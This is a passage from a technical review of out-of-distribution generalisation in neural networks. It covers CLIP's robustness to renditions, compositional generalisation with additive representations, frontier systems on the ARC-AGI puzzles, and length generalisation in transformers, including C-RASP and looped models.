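CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The second row shows that the lack of renditions caused this loss, because the training set in that row also excluded ambiguous images. With training sets of 4 to 57 million images, the photograph-only model usually had about 40% of the accuracy on renditions of a model trained on the same number of random images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger data sets, but that is an extrapolation, because the best CLIP models train on billions of images.

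This changes the conclusion of the 2023 study. Much of CLIP's success with sketches depends on having trained on other sketches, even though it does not need a near-copy of the test sketch. Photographs also help a little. The photograph-only model did far better than chance on renditions, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. On unusual photographs, such as ObjectNet's, the photograph-only model had as much effective robustness as CLIP trained on unfiltered LAION. But web photographs probably include many unusual backgrounds and angles, so these tests may not be far out of distribution either.

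### Does a sketch count as out-of-distribution?

Sketches are rare in ImageNet, but an estimated 8% to 14% of the LAION images are renditions, which include sketches. Renditions are therefore only about 7 to 13 times as common in a test made up entirely of them as in the training data. If the test renditions are otherwise similar to those in training, this shift is mild enough for Aaronson and colleagues' theorem to apply, and a proportionately larger training set is enough to handle it. In that case, CLIP's accuracy on sketches reflects something closer to ordinary learning from a small part of the training data than to transfer to a new style.

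This matters for explaining why networks generalise, because 17.8% is a much better estimate than 39.6% of transfer from photographs to renditions, but it makes no difference to someone who just needs a model that recognises sketches. The 2023 study leaves open whether a network can generalise compositionally by recognising a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals.

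Effective robustness also depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), CLIP models trained on YFCC appear more robust than ImageNet models when in-distribution accuracy is measured on ImageNet, but less robust when it is measured on held-out YFCC images. A model tends to do worse on a reference set that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model easily exceeds.

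Shi and colleagues therefore predicted OOD accuracy from two in-distribution accuracies, $x$ and $y$, one for each training set:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b.$$

CLIP models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points when measured against ImageNet alone, but zero when measured against both ImageNet and LAION. Using both also raised the share of the variation between models that the formula explained on ImageNet-R from 22% to 98%. For larger LAION models that were not used to fit the formula, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

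The result means that CLIP recognises unfamiliar kinds of images about as well as its performance on both reference sets would predict, with no extra ability to transfer. Its advantage on sketches could still be real, because the LAION test images probably include renditions, so accuracy on them already reflects some of the skill needed to recognise sketches.

The ordinary classifiers in these comparisons included vision transformers and ResNets with 18 to 101 layers. Shi and colleagues did not study depth separately, but one formula predicted the results of all these models well, so depth probably has no large effect on transfer beyond its effect on in-distribution accuracy.

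### What remains for the architecture

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) allows a more direct comparison, because some of the CLIP models it tests have different image encoders but the same training data. The table shows average accuracy across ImageNet and six related test sets, and accuracy on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial corruptions that depend on the scene's depth, such as fog that thickens with distance. LAION-2B and DFN-2B are collections of about two billion images, and a trained network was used to filter poor examples out of DFN-2B.

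| Image encoder | Training data | ImageNet and related sets | Severe corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | LAION-2B | 64% | 34% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) | LAION-2B | 64% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 70% | 40% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger transformer) | LAION-2B | 72% | 42% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 78% | 50% |

Replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference here, and the two also perform similarly on ImageNet at large scale. Better data added 6 points on the related test sets, and a larger transformer added 8. The choice of network therefore still affects out-of-distribution accuracy, though it mostly moves models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy.

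Tu and colleagues found one advantage for convolution. Among CLIP models trained on LAION, accuracy on corrupted images rose more steeply with ordinary ImageNet accuracy for convolutional encoders than for transformers, especially when the corruption was severe. This suggests that the architecture can affect robustness to particular changes even when the data are the same. However, the steeper slope doesn't mean that convolutional encoders do better on corrupted images at every level of ordinary accuracy, and the two similar-sized encoders in the table differ by only one point.

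Robustness also varies with the kind of change. Tu and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs by how the object differed from a typical example. Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than other models on six of ten kinds of difference, including unusual colour, texture and size. They did worse on unusual poses and partly hidden objects. Models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's data, but less robust to unusual backgrounds and poses. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion LAION images all followed the same trend, which again suggests that the source of the data matters more than the amount.

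The training objective also affects which cues a model uses. On images with conflicting shape and texture, Tu and colleagues found that a CLIP model chose shape 57.5% of the time. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet lowered this to 40.1% with an ordinary classification loss, but only to 56.1% with a contrastive loss. Both runs used the same photographs, so the data alone can't explain the stronger texture bias.

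Results from newer models are harder to interpret because these models often change several things at once. SigLIP scored 68% on classification, compared with 59% for an OpenAI CLIP model with the same type of encoder. But the two models used different losses and were trained on different collections of images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the loss.

Designers can build the effect of rotating a molecule into a network's architecture, but nobody knows how to do this for the difference between a photograph and a sketch, so networks have to learn that difference from examples.

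### Images with few examples on the web

Scientific imaging often has no dataset equivalent to LAION. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) studied one such case, the detection of prostate tumours in infrared images. Each pixel records how strongly the tissue absorbs each of ten wavelengths of infrared light, which reveals the tissue's chemical composition. The researchers also stained the same tissue with the usual dyes and photographed it, so they could compare networks on matching infrared and stained images.

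A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on each kind of image, and tested on patients who were not in the training data, classified 83.9% of the stained images correctly but only 76.4% of the infrared ones. Always answering "no tumour" would score about 69%, the share of all the images that contained no tumour.

The infrared images did contain the necessary information. When Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on the results scored 83.2%. But the average spectrum of an infrared image was enough to classify it fairly well, so the network trained on the infrared images learned little about the shape and arrangement of the tissue. Replacing each infrared image with its average spectrum reduced accuracy by less than half a point, while the same change to the stained images reduced it by more than 20 points. This is simplicity bias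 again, but here the simple cue is a real sign of cancer, not an accident of the training data. Methods that suppress simple cues therefore risk removing useful information.

Newer architectures helped only a little. ConvNeXt improved accuracy by 2.5 points, a type of vision transformer by 0.9 and an MLP-based network by 1.9. Most of the techniques designed to improve robustness added 2 to 4 points. Combining the infrared images with their artificially stained versions worked best, at 84.7%. The conversion made the existing information about the patient's tissue easier for the classifier to learn from, without adding any new information.

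The study covered only 14 patients, and the 95% confidence intervals extended about five percentage points or more on either side of each accuracy, so it can't reliably rank the architectures. Pathologists also labelled the tissue using the stained images, which may have favoured the networks trained on those images. Oh and colleagues add that the failure may not occur in other infrared tasks. In another study of prostate tissue, which labelled individual pixels instead of whole images, networks did benefit from seeing the surrounding tissue.

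## When can a network handle new combinations of parts it knows?

Anyone who understands "Mary loves John" also understands "John loves Mary". In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time could not explain this. A network might learn to handle both sentences, but nothing in its design ensured that learning one would enable it to handle the other.

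In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks could handle new combinations using SCAN, a data set that pairs commands with sequences of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes two jumps. Recurrent networks did almost perfectly on commands held out at random. But when the training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, alongside many combinations of other verbs, the networks almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test, CFQ, whose training and test questions contain the same elements in similar proportions but combine them as differently as possible. Another later test, COGS, uses new combinations in English sentences.

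In 2023, Lake and Baroni showed that a standard transformer could pass many such tests if it was trained on a long series of small invented languages. The words had new meanings in each language, so the network had to work out those meanings from a few examples and then combine them. This result counters the claim that neural networks can't combine known parts in new ways at all. But the test languages came from the same source as the training languages, so in one sense the new combinations were in-distribution.

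### More pairs help more than more pictures

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) studies how many combinations of two attributes, such as colour and shape, a network has to train on before it can handle the rest. If each attribute has $n$ possible values, there are $n^2$ combinations. In training, each value appears with $k$ values of the other attribute. With $n = 4$ and $k = 2$, for example, the network trains on pictures of 8 of the 16 combinations, and then has to name both attributes in pictures of the other 8.

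The researchers trained a 50-layer ResNet from scratch on several sets of artificial images. When each attribute had three values and each value appeared with two partners in training, the network was almost always right on familiar pairs. On new pairs, its accuracy at naming handwritten digits fell by about 78%. In every data set, though, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3% to 17%. Simplicity bias would produce this pattern if the network recognises the easier attribute directly and uses it as a clue to the harder one. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test pairs to choose the best version of each network.

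Adding more pictures of the same pairs didn't solve the problem. After a fourfold increase in training data, accuracy on new pairs was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. However, this experiment used $k = 1$, so each colour came with only one shape, as with the red squares and blue circles, and the training labels didn't separate colour from shape. If the network always answers with one of the training pairs, at most one of its two answers can be right on a new pair, so its average accuracy can't exceed 50%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much extra data would help when each value has two or more partners, which lets the labels separate the attributes.

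Training on more of the pairs greatly improved accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was no better than chance when the training data covered less than 10% of the grid, 60% to 80% when they covered between a quarter and three-quarters, and above 90% on most data sets when they covered more than three-quarters. Replacing the ResNet with a vision transformer did not improve the results.

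Uselis and colleagues also found that networks generalised better when each attribute had more values. In that experiment, training left out only one pairing for each value, so the share of pairs included in training also rose, from two-thirds with three values to 90% with ten. This makes it hard to say how much the number of values matters by itself.

A network that must be trained on three-quarters of all pairs gains little from the parts those pairs share. Real data sets cover far less. In LAION-400M, most adjective-noun combinations are missing or very rare, including plausible ones such as "melted apple".

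### Why additive representations generalise

Networks that did well on new pairs had a particular kind of representation, in which each attribute contributes its own vector and the vectors add up:

$$h(\text{colour}, \text{shape}) = u_{\text{colour}} + v_{\text{shape}}.$$

Suppose a layer with two units gives these representations for three kinds of object:

| | Cup | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| White | (1, 1) | (0, 3) |
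| Green | (3, 2) | not in training data |

Changing a cup from white to green adds (2, 1). If the representation is additive, the same change to a bowl adds the same amount, so green bowls must be at (2, 4). A classifier trained on the other three objects will get them right. For instance, the score $2x + y$ is 3 for both white objects and 8 for the green cup, so a sensible classifier puts the boundary halfway, at 5.5. The green bowl also scores 8, which puts it on the same side as the green cup.

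Now suppose the network places green bowls at (1, 0) instead. Their score is 2, so the classifier labels them white. The colour is still easy to read from the representation, because the score $x - y$ separates green objects from white ones in all four cases. But a classifier would only learn to use that score if its training data included green bowls.

A linear probe that succeeds on all combinations doesn't show that the network will handle new ones. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on pictures of all the pairs, including those missing from the network's training data. Once the network had been trained on about a quarter of the pairs, the probes recovered both attributes almost perfectly. But its representations became strongly additive, and its accuracy on new pairs passed 90%, only when it had been trained on more than three-quarters of them.

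If the representations are exactly additive, training on each value with two partners is enough for a linear classifier to get every new pair right. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 pairs. One partner is not enough, because it gives only the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, which could be split in many ways. With two partners, the training pairs form a ring: red cup, red bowl, green bowl, green plate, and so on back to the start. Each step changes one attribute, so it gives the difference between two colours or two shapes, and adding these differences to a training pair can produce any other pair. The proof also requires the attribute vectors to be as independent as possible, spanning $2n - 1$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of values per attribute.

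The ring is essential because it links all the colours and objects. If red and green came only with cups and bowls, and blue and white only with plates and jugs, each colour and object would still have two partners, but nothing would link the two halves of the grid, and the classifier might fail on a red plate.

The theorem assumes an additive representation and doesn't establish how a network would acquire one. Uselis and colleagues therefore tested large pre-trained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, using two partners per value. On every data set, the best network was more than 90% accurate on at least one attribute, but no network was perfect. CLIP did better on colour and DINOv2 on shape, so their representations seem additive for some attributes but not others.

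### Do representations have to be additive?

Conversely, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a network can meet a strict standard of compositional generalisation only if its representations are additive and different attributes change them in perpendicular directions. They assume that each attribute has two values, that the network producing the representations is fixed, and that a linear classifier is trained on those representations by gradient descent with the usual classification loss.

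The classifier must be right on every combination and give the same probabilities, whichever training set it receives from a given family. In one such family, each training set contains a starting combination plus one variant for each attribute, in which only that attribute changes. The table of cups and bowls is the case with two attributes.

In the table, changing colour adds (2, 1) and changing shape adds (−1, 2), which are perpendicular directions. Suppose changing a cup into a bowl adds (2, 0) instead. White cups are still at (1, 1) and green cups at (3, 2), but white bowls move to (3, 1) and green bowls to (5, 2). The representation is still additive, but the directions are no longer perpendicular. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent gradually approaches the one that leaves the widest gap. If green bowls are missing from training, that boundary is $y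 = 1.5$, and green bowls fall on the correct side. If white bowls are missing instead, the boundary is $2x + y = 5.5$. For white bowls, $2x + y = 7$, so the network wrongly classifies them as green.

The word "requires" in the paper's title is therefore justified only if the classifier must work with any permitted training set. With the skewed representation, the classifier still succeeds on all four objects if the missing one is the green bowl. Uselis and colleagues call the demand for identical probabilities an idealisation, and acknowledge that in practice developers train the whole network once on one data set.

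They then measured how close pre-trained vision networks come to this ideal. An additive formula explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the representations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different attributes were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.1. Networks with more additive representations were also more accurate on new combinations. This is a correlation across existing networks, so a third factor, such as better training data, could have improved both.

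### Why another study found that scale is enough

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) seem to contradict the result on data size. They built families of tasks from $M$ modules, each a matrix of weights. For each task, they chose up to $K$ modules and added them in varying strengths to form a small neural network. A plain MLP then received an input and a description of the task, and had to reproduce the small network's output.

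The MLP got better at tasks it had never trained on as the researchers added training tasks and made it larger. The improvement with size was not guaranteed, because a larger network can also memorise more. The number of training tasks needed for near-perfect results grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that an MLP can represent the whole family of tasks with a number of units proportional to $M$, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many. They suggest that a bias towards simple solutions leads training to the compact solution, but they have not proved that gradient descent will find it.

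Redhardt and colleagues increased the data by adding new combinations of modules, while Uselis and colleagues, in their data-size test, added more pictures of the same combinations. Both groups therefore found that new combinations help.

They also used very different levels of coverage. Suppose each task combines 3 modules out of 16. There are 560 possible tasks, and a random 10% of them gives 56 for training. More than three-quarters of all module pairs still appear in at least one of those 56 tasks, so a network can face mostly new tasks while having seen most of the pairs they contain. In a grid of colours and shapes, by contrast, each combination is a single pair, so holding out 90% of the combinations removes 90% of the pairs.

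Redhardt and colleagues identified two conditions that the training tasks must meet. Every module must appear in at least one training task, and no group of modules may appear only with each other. The second condition rules out training sets that split into unconnected groups, like the two separate halves of the grid. Without it, different families of tasks can match on every training task but differ on the rest, so no amount of training can distinguish them. In experiments, breaking either condition made generalisation much worse. Generalisation also got worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were unusually common.

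The networks also receive different inputs. A network that classifies pictures has to find colour and shape in the pixels, whereas in the simplest version of Redhardt and colleagues' task, the network receives a separate number for each module. Having separate numbers makes the problem easier but isn't essential. The MLP also generalised well when the task description was a sentence, when a random network had scrambled it, and when it consisted only of examples of the task, although some of these versions needed a larger MLP. In every version, the description contained enough information to identify the task, and a linear probe could recover the modules from the hidden activations of networks that generalised.

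Networks can also fail when they receive the parts separately. Redhardt and colleagues gave networks the module numbers directly, and in those that failed to generalise, the deeper layers had lost this information.

In the *COGITAO* experiments, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained small transformers to change objects on a grid, for example by rotating them or moving them up. A separate symbol specified the transformation for each step. After training on single transformations and some pairs, the best network got 81% of grids exactly right on familiar sequences. On new pairs of the same transformations, the four networks scored between 0% and 0.1%. They sometimes applied a transformation from the training data instead of the one requested. Neither more examples nor longer training improved generalisation, and larger models helped little.

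These networks had only about a million parameters, and a grid counted as correct only if every cell was right. The main experiments also kept the set of training sequences fixed, so they don't show whether training on many more sequences would have solved the problem, as Redhardt and colleagues' results suggest it might.

### What adding up parts cannot do

Some tasks can't be solved by adding up a contribution from each part. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, proved what this implies for kernel models, which keep their features fixed and learn only how to weight them. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. For an input with two parts, $a$ and $b$, such a model computes

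$$f(a, b) = f_1(a) + f_2(b) + f_{12}(a, b).$$

The last term lets the model fit any training data. But that term is zero for pairs missing from the training data, so for those pairs the model can only add a value for $a$ to a value for $b$.

This rules out a basic kind of reasoning. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to decide whether two items belong together. From "A goes with B" and "B goes with C", it should conclude that A goes with C. A positive output means yes and a negative one means no. If the following pairs are all new, the model needs

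$$f_1(A) + f_2(C) > 0, \qquad f_1(D) + f_2(F) > 0,$$

$$f_1(A) + f_2(F) < 0, \qquad f_1(D) + f_2(C) < 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that $f_1(A) + f_2(C) + f_1(D) + f_2(F)$ is positive. Adding those in the second line shows that the same sum is negative, so no choice of values can satisfy both lines. In ranking, by contrast, the model can give each item a score and subtract one score from the other, so it can learn from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C.

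Even when addition is the right rule, a kernel model can get it wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied the task of adding two numbers from −4 to 4, represented by arbitrary symbols. The training data contain every pair in which at least one symbol comes from a chosen set of $p$ symbols whose values average zero. On new pairs, the model returns the true sum multiplied by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S},$$

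where $S$ is the weight that the representation gives to each individual part. At its maximum of ½, the representation contains no information about specific pairs and $m = 1$. If $S = 0.4$ and every training pair includes a zero ($p = 1$), then $m$ is two-thirds and the model answers about 4.7 for 3 + 4. The reason is that it partly memorises the training pairs, using a term that vanishes on new ones. With five such symbols instead of one, the answer rises to about 6.4. Here too, wider coverage reduces the error.

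Adding layers to a ReLU network with random hidden layers eventually makes this problem worse, because the network relies less on individual parts and more on whole combinations. In the limit of infinite depth, it becomes a lookup table that memorises its training data and generalises to nothing new. Depth by itself therefore gives no preference for reusing parts. Training the hidden layers can change this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that depth harms ordinary networks.

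Lippl and Stachenfeld tested how far the theory extends to trained networks by training convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers on pairs of pictures instead of symbols. On new pairs, these networks also returned sums that were too close to zero, and more training pairs reduced the error.

They also tested a task in which a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. In the hardest version, the training data omitted every case in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. Guessing from the context alone would then be right in two-thirds of the training cases but wrong in all the omitted ones. The trained networks scored below chance on the omitted cases, as they would if they had learned this shortcut.

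The impossibility proof doesn't cover networks that learn new features, and the experiments with deep networks used tasks that addition can solve. The proof therefore sets a limit on one way of learning, and deep networks seem to learn in a similar way when the task allows it.

### Recognising new combinations by generating them

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* that new combinations are easier to draw than to recognise. The steps for drawing a penguin and a desert stay much the same when the two first appear together, but a rule for recognising penguins can depend on everything that has appeared around them.

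They make this precise for a decoder $f$, which turns descriptions of the parts, $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, into an image. In the simplest case, the parts contribute to the image independently, so for any two parts

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_k\, \partial z_l} = 0.$$

A designer can build this condition into the decoder, and it then holds for new combinations too. An encoder, which turns an image into a description of its parts, must meet a corresponding condition that depends on the set of possible images, including those of new combinations. Nobody has seen those images, so the designer can't specify the condition in advance.

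Brady and colleagues trained vision transformers as encoders on artificial pictures of animals. All the models were almost perfect on familiar combinations. When an animal appeared against a background that was new for it, they were right less than 8% of the time, counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. Accuracy was between 53% and 65% on new combinations of animal and texture, and at least 96% on new pairs of animals. The animals never overlapped, so these results suggest that new combinations are much easier when the parts don't interact.

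A decoder can help in two ways. The first is to adjust the encoder's initial description of an image until the decoder's output matches the image. The second is to generate images of new combinations with the decoder and train the encoder on them. Both methods clearly improved accuracy on new pairs of animal and background without any new photographs. For textures, only the first method was possible, because the model represented an animal and its texture as a single part.

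Starting from an encoder pre-trained on a large image collection also helped, and larger collections generally helped more. But such a collection may already contain penguins on sand, in which case part of the improvement comes from wider coverage. The theory also assumes that images arise in a particular way, and the tests used only artificial scenes.

### Frontier systems and unfamiliar problems

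The largest current systems do very well on problems designed to be new. The best-known tests are the ARC-AGI puzzles, a series started by the researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the system has to apply it to another grid. The third version is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

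Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25% on the private test, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when the test setup also preserved its earlier reasoning. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

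AI systems have also proved new theorems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if removing a single line from a network of points and lines never disconnects any part of it, the network has a collection of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces use each edge twice. The same model at first scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, but its score tripled when OpenAI preserved its reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, without changing its weights. Low scores on new problems can therefore come from how a system keeps track of its work as well as from how well it generalises.

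These results leave little doubt that systems built on neural networks can solve many problems they have never seen. It is much harder to tell whether this is compositional generalisation in the sense of the grid experiments. In those experiments the researchers knew exactly which pairs the network had seen, whereas the training data of the largest models are mostly secret. A private test set ensures that the exact puzzles are new, but the training data could still have included similar puzzles with the same combinations of rules. Such overlap can make a large difference. When researchers retrained CLIP without sketches and paintings, its accuracy on such images fell by more than half.

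The proof raises a similar difficulty. It can't have been in the training data, because it didn't exist yet. But every proof combines known definitions and rules of inference, so in a weak sense every new proof is a new combination of known parts. It would be more informative to know how far this proof's combination of ideas departs from those in the mathematical papers the model trained on, but that would require access to the training data and a way to measure the distance between proofs.

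How these systems work also complicates the comparison. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements, in a shorthand of its own, and used them to plan. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs several copies of an open-source language model, which write small programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and test them. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-3, it recorded confirmed and rejected rules in files, without training any weights on the test games, and scored 75.56%.

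A program that rotates an object and then moves it will do so correctly whether or not anyone has combined those steps before. Once a model can write such a program, the programming language guarantees that the steps combine properly. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that reasoning needs symbols that keep their meaning in new combinations, and here the network writes those symbols as text. The network still has the hard task of finding the right program. The small transformers in the *COGITAO* experiments had to produce the finished grid directly, without a programming language to combine the steps for them.

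Training only on known data avoids much of the uncertainty. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles. According to Vakde, every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so only the combinations are new. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The training included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers, so this isn't a pure test of transfer. The large systems' much higher scores could come from broader training data, greater size, or the ability to write and test programs. No published comparison varies these one at a time.

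## Can a network carry a learned procedure to longer or more deeply nested problems?

Someone who has learned long addition on five-digit numbers can also add fifty-digit numbers, because the longer problem only repeats the same steps. A network that learns the steps from short problems may still fail on long ones, where every step is familiar but the input as a whole is out of distribution.

### Following a ball under five cups

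Suppose a ball is under cup 3 of five. Someone swaps cups 3 and 5, then 5 and 1, then 1 and 2. The ball moves to cup 5, then to cup 1, then to cup 2. Each swap's effect on the ball depends on where the earlier swaps left it, so the obvious method is to follow the swaps one at a time.

Each layer of a network uses the output of the layer before it, so a network with $L$ layers can perform at most $L$ steps in sequence. If each layer follows one swap, a 24-layer network can follow only 24 swaps. It can follow more by merging neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements of all five cups. Each round merges every pair at once and halves the list, so nine rounds are enough for 512 swaps. But the network then has to learn how any two of the 120 possible rearrangements combine, which is 14,400 cases, and a fixed number of layers still limits how many swaps it can follow.

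A looped transformer can carry out swaps one at a time without running out of layers. If one pass through its block of layers carries out one swap, 512 passes carry out 512 swaps with the same weights. This works only if the block still carries out a swap correctly on the 512th pass.

### Why accuracy drops on longer inputs

Length generalisation can fail because of how a network represents position, as well as because it has too few layers. Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the input. If no training example is longer than 50 tokens, training never adjusts the vector for position 51. A common remedy is to number the positions in each training example from a random starting value, so that all the vectors get some training.

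Attention also spreads over more tokens as the input grows, so a relevant token that stands out in a short input can get little of the weight in a long one. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, avoid this by multiplying every score by the logarithm of the input length $n$. A token that originally scored $g$ points higher than the rest then gets a weight of

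$$\frac{n^g}{n^g + n - 1}.$$

With $g = 2$, that is 92% among 10 tokens and 99.9% among 1,000.

A network can also learn a rule that works only at the training lengths. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count from one number to another. After training on sequences of every length up to 50, a model counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise to longer ones at all. If every sequence contains 50 numbers, for example, the rule "stop after 50 numbers" fits the data as well as "stop at the second number in the question".

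### Tasks with short programs

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. They defined RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer's layers. A program can compare tokens, combine information from selected tokens and refer to the next or previous position. It can't contain loops or do arithmetic with positions, and each line needs at most one layer. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

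Whether the models could copy lists longer than those in training depended on whether symbols repeated. If every symbol is different, the model can find the symbol it has just written in the original list and write the one that follows. Models trained on lists of up to 40 different symbols copied lists of 50 perfectly. If the list contains only a's and b's, the last symbol written appears in many places, so the model has to keep track of exact positions. RASP-L doesn't allow this, and the models failed on longer lists. On addition and parity, the models did no better than guessing on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

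The conjecture also suggested how to make addition easier. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that passes through all three columns. If the model writes the answer backwards, it can deal with one carry at a time. With this change, and labels marking matching digits, most models trained on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry passed through every column. Models that wrote the answer in the normal order failed on these sums. Random sums rarely contain long carries, so a model could fit most of the training data without learning a rule that handles them. Once the training data included carries of all lengths, models that wrote the answer in the normal order could generalise too.

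### What researchers have proved

RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so it was hard to prove that no RASP-L program could solve a given task. Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a related language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the tokens so far that meet some condition, add and subtract these counts, and check which is larger. For example, it can test whether brackets are balanced by checking that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the two totals are equal at the end. No C-RASP program can compute parity. Nor can one do the seemingly easy task of deciding whether the last letter before a row of blanks was a "b", because the number of b's doesn't determine which letter came last.

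Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program. The learner is given the right answer for every input up to length $n/2$ and chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits them all. Their measure of simplicity, which includes the number of layers and the size and precision of the weights, leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length. Once $n is large enough, the data rule out every wrong algorithm, so the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length $n$.

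Real training doesn't work like this, but the theory still predicted its results. Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on 17 simple formal languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages with C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient test for whether a language has a C-RASP program, which works for any language that a machine with finite memory can recognise. Its experiments show the same split. Expressive power doesn't explain the difference, because transformers can in principle express tasks both with and without C-RASP programs, as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out.

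The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs need to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute this length from the size of the program, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether two programs always agree, by checking every string up to the computed length, but they showed that this problem is undecidable. Fixed-precision transformers have a computable bound, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) had already given an explicit bound for a restricted class of two-layer programs.

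The number of layers matters too. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that deeper C-RASP programs can solve more tasks than shallower ones, and that program depth matches the number of layers in a certain kind of transformer. They also report that this theory predicted how many layers transformers without position codes needed to generalise to longer inputs on a family of sequential tasks. This is direct evidence that depth can affect transfer as well as what a network can express. But no C-RASP program with a fixed number of layers can compute parity.

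### Repeating the same layers

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) studied tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve when run repeatedly, including copying, parity and addition. The looped transformers adapted their number of passes to the problem and generalised to longer inputs better than the alternatives tested.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, added loops to an existing language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by repeating the middle eight of its 24 layers. Their task was like the cup problem, but each of five boxes held a different item, and the model had to name the contents of every box after a series of swaps. After training on up to 32 swaps, the model was right on 95.5% of sequences of 512 swaps, averaged over six training runs. An earlier looped design scored 55.7%.

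They compared several ways of training the loops on a version of the task with up to 16 moves in training and 256 at test time. The model had to identify the contents of only one box, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each percentage in the table comes from a separate training run.

| Loops during training | What the model had to predict | Representations rescaled? | Accuracy at 256 moves |
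|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | Final answer after every loop | Yes | 21%, 21% |
| One per move | Final answer after the last loop | No | 15% |
| One per move | Final answer after the last loop | Yes | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| One per move | Current state after each loop | No | 20% |
| Random number | Current state after each loop | Yes | 75%, 30% |
| One per move | Current state after each loop | Yes | 100%, 100%, 99% |

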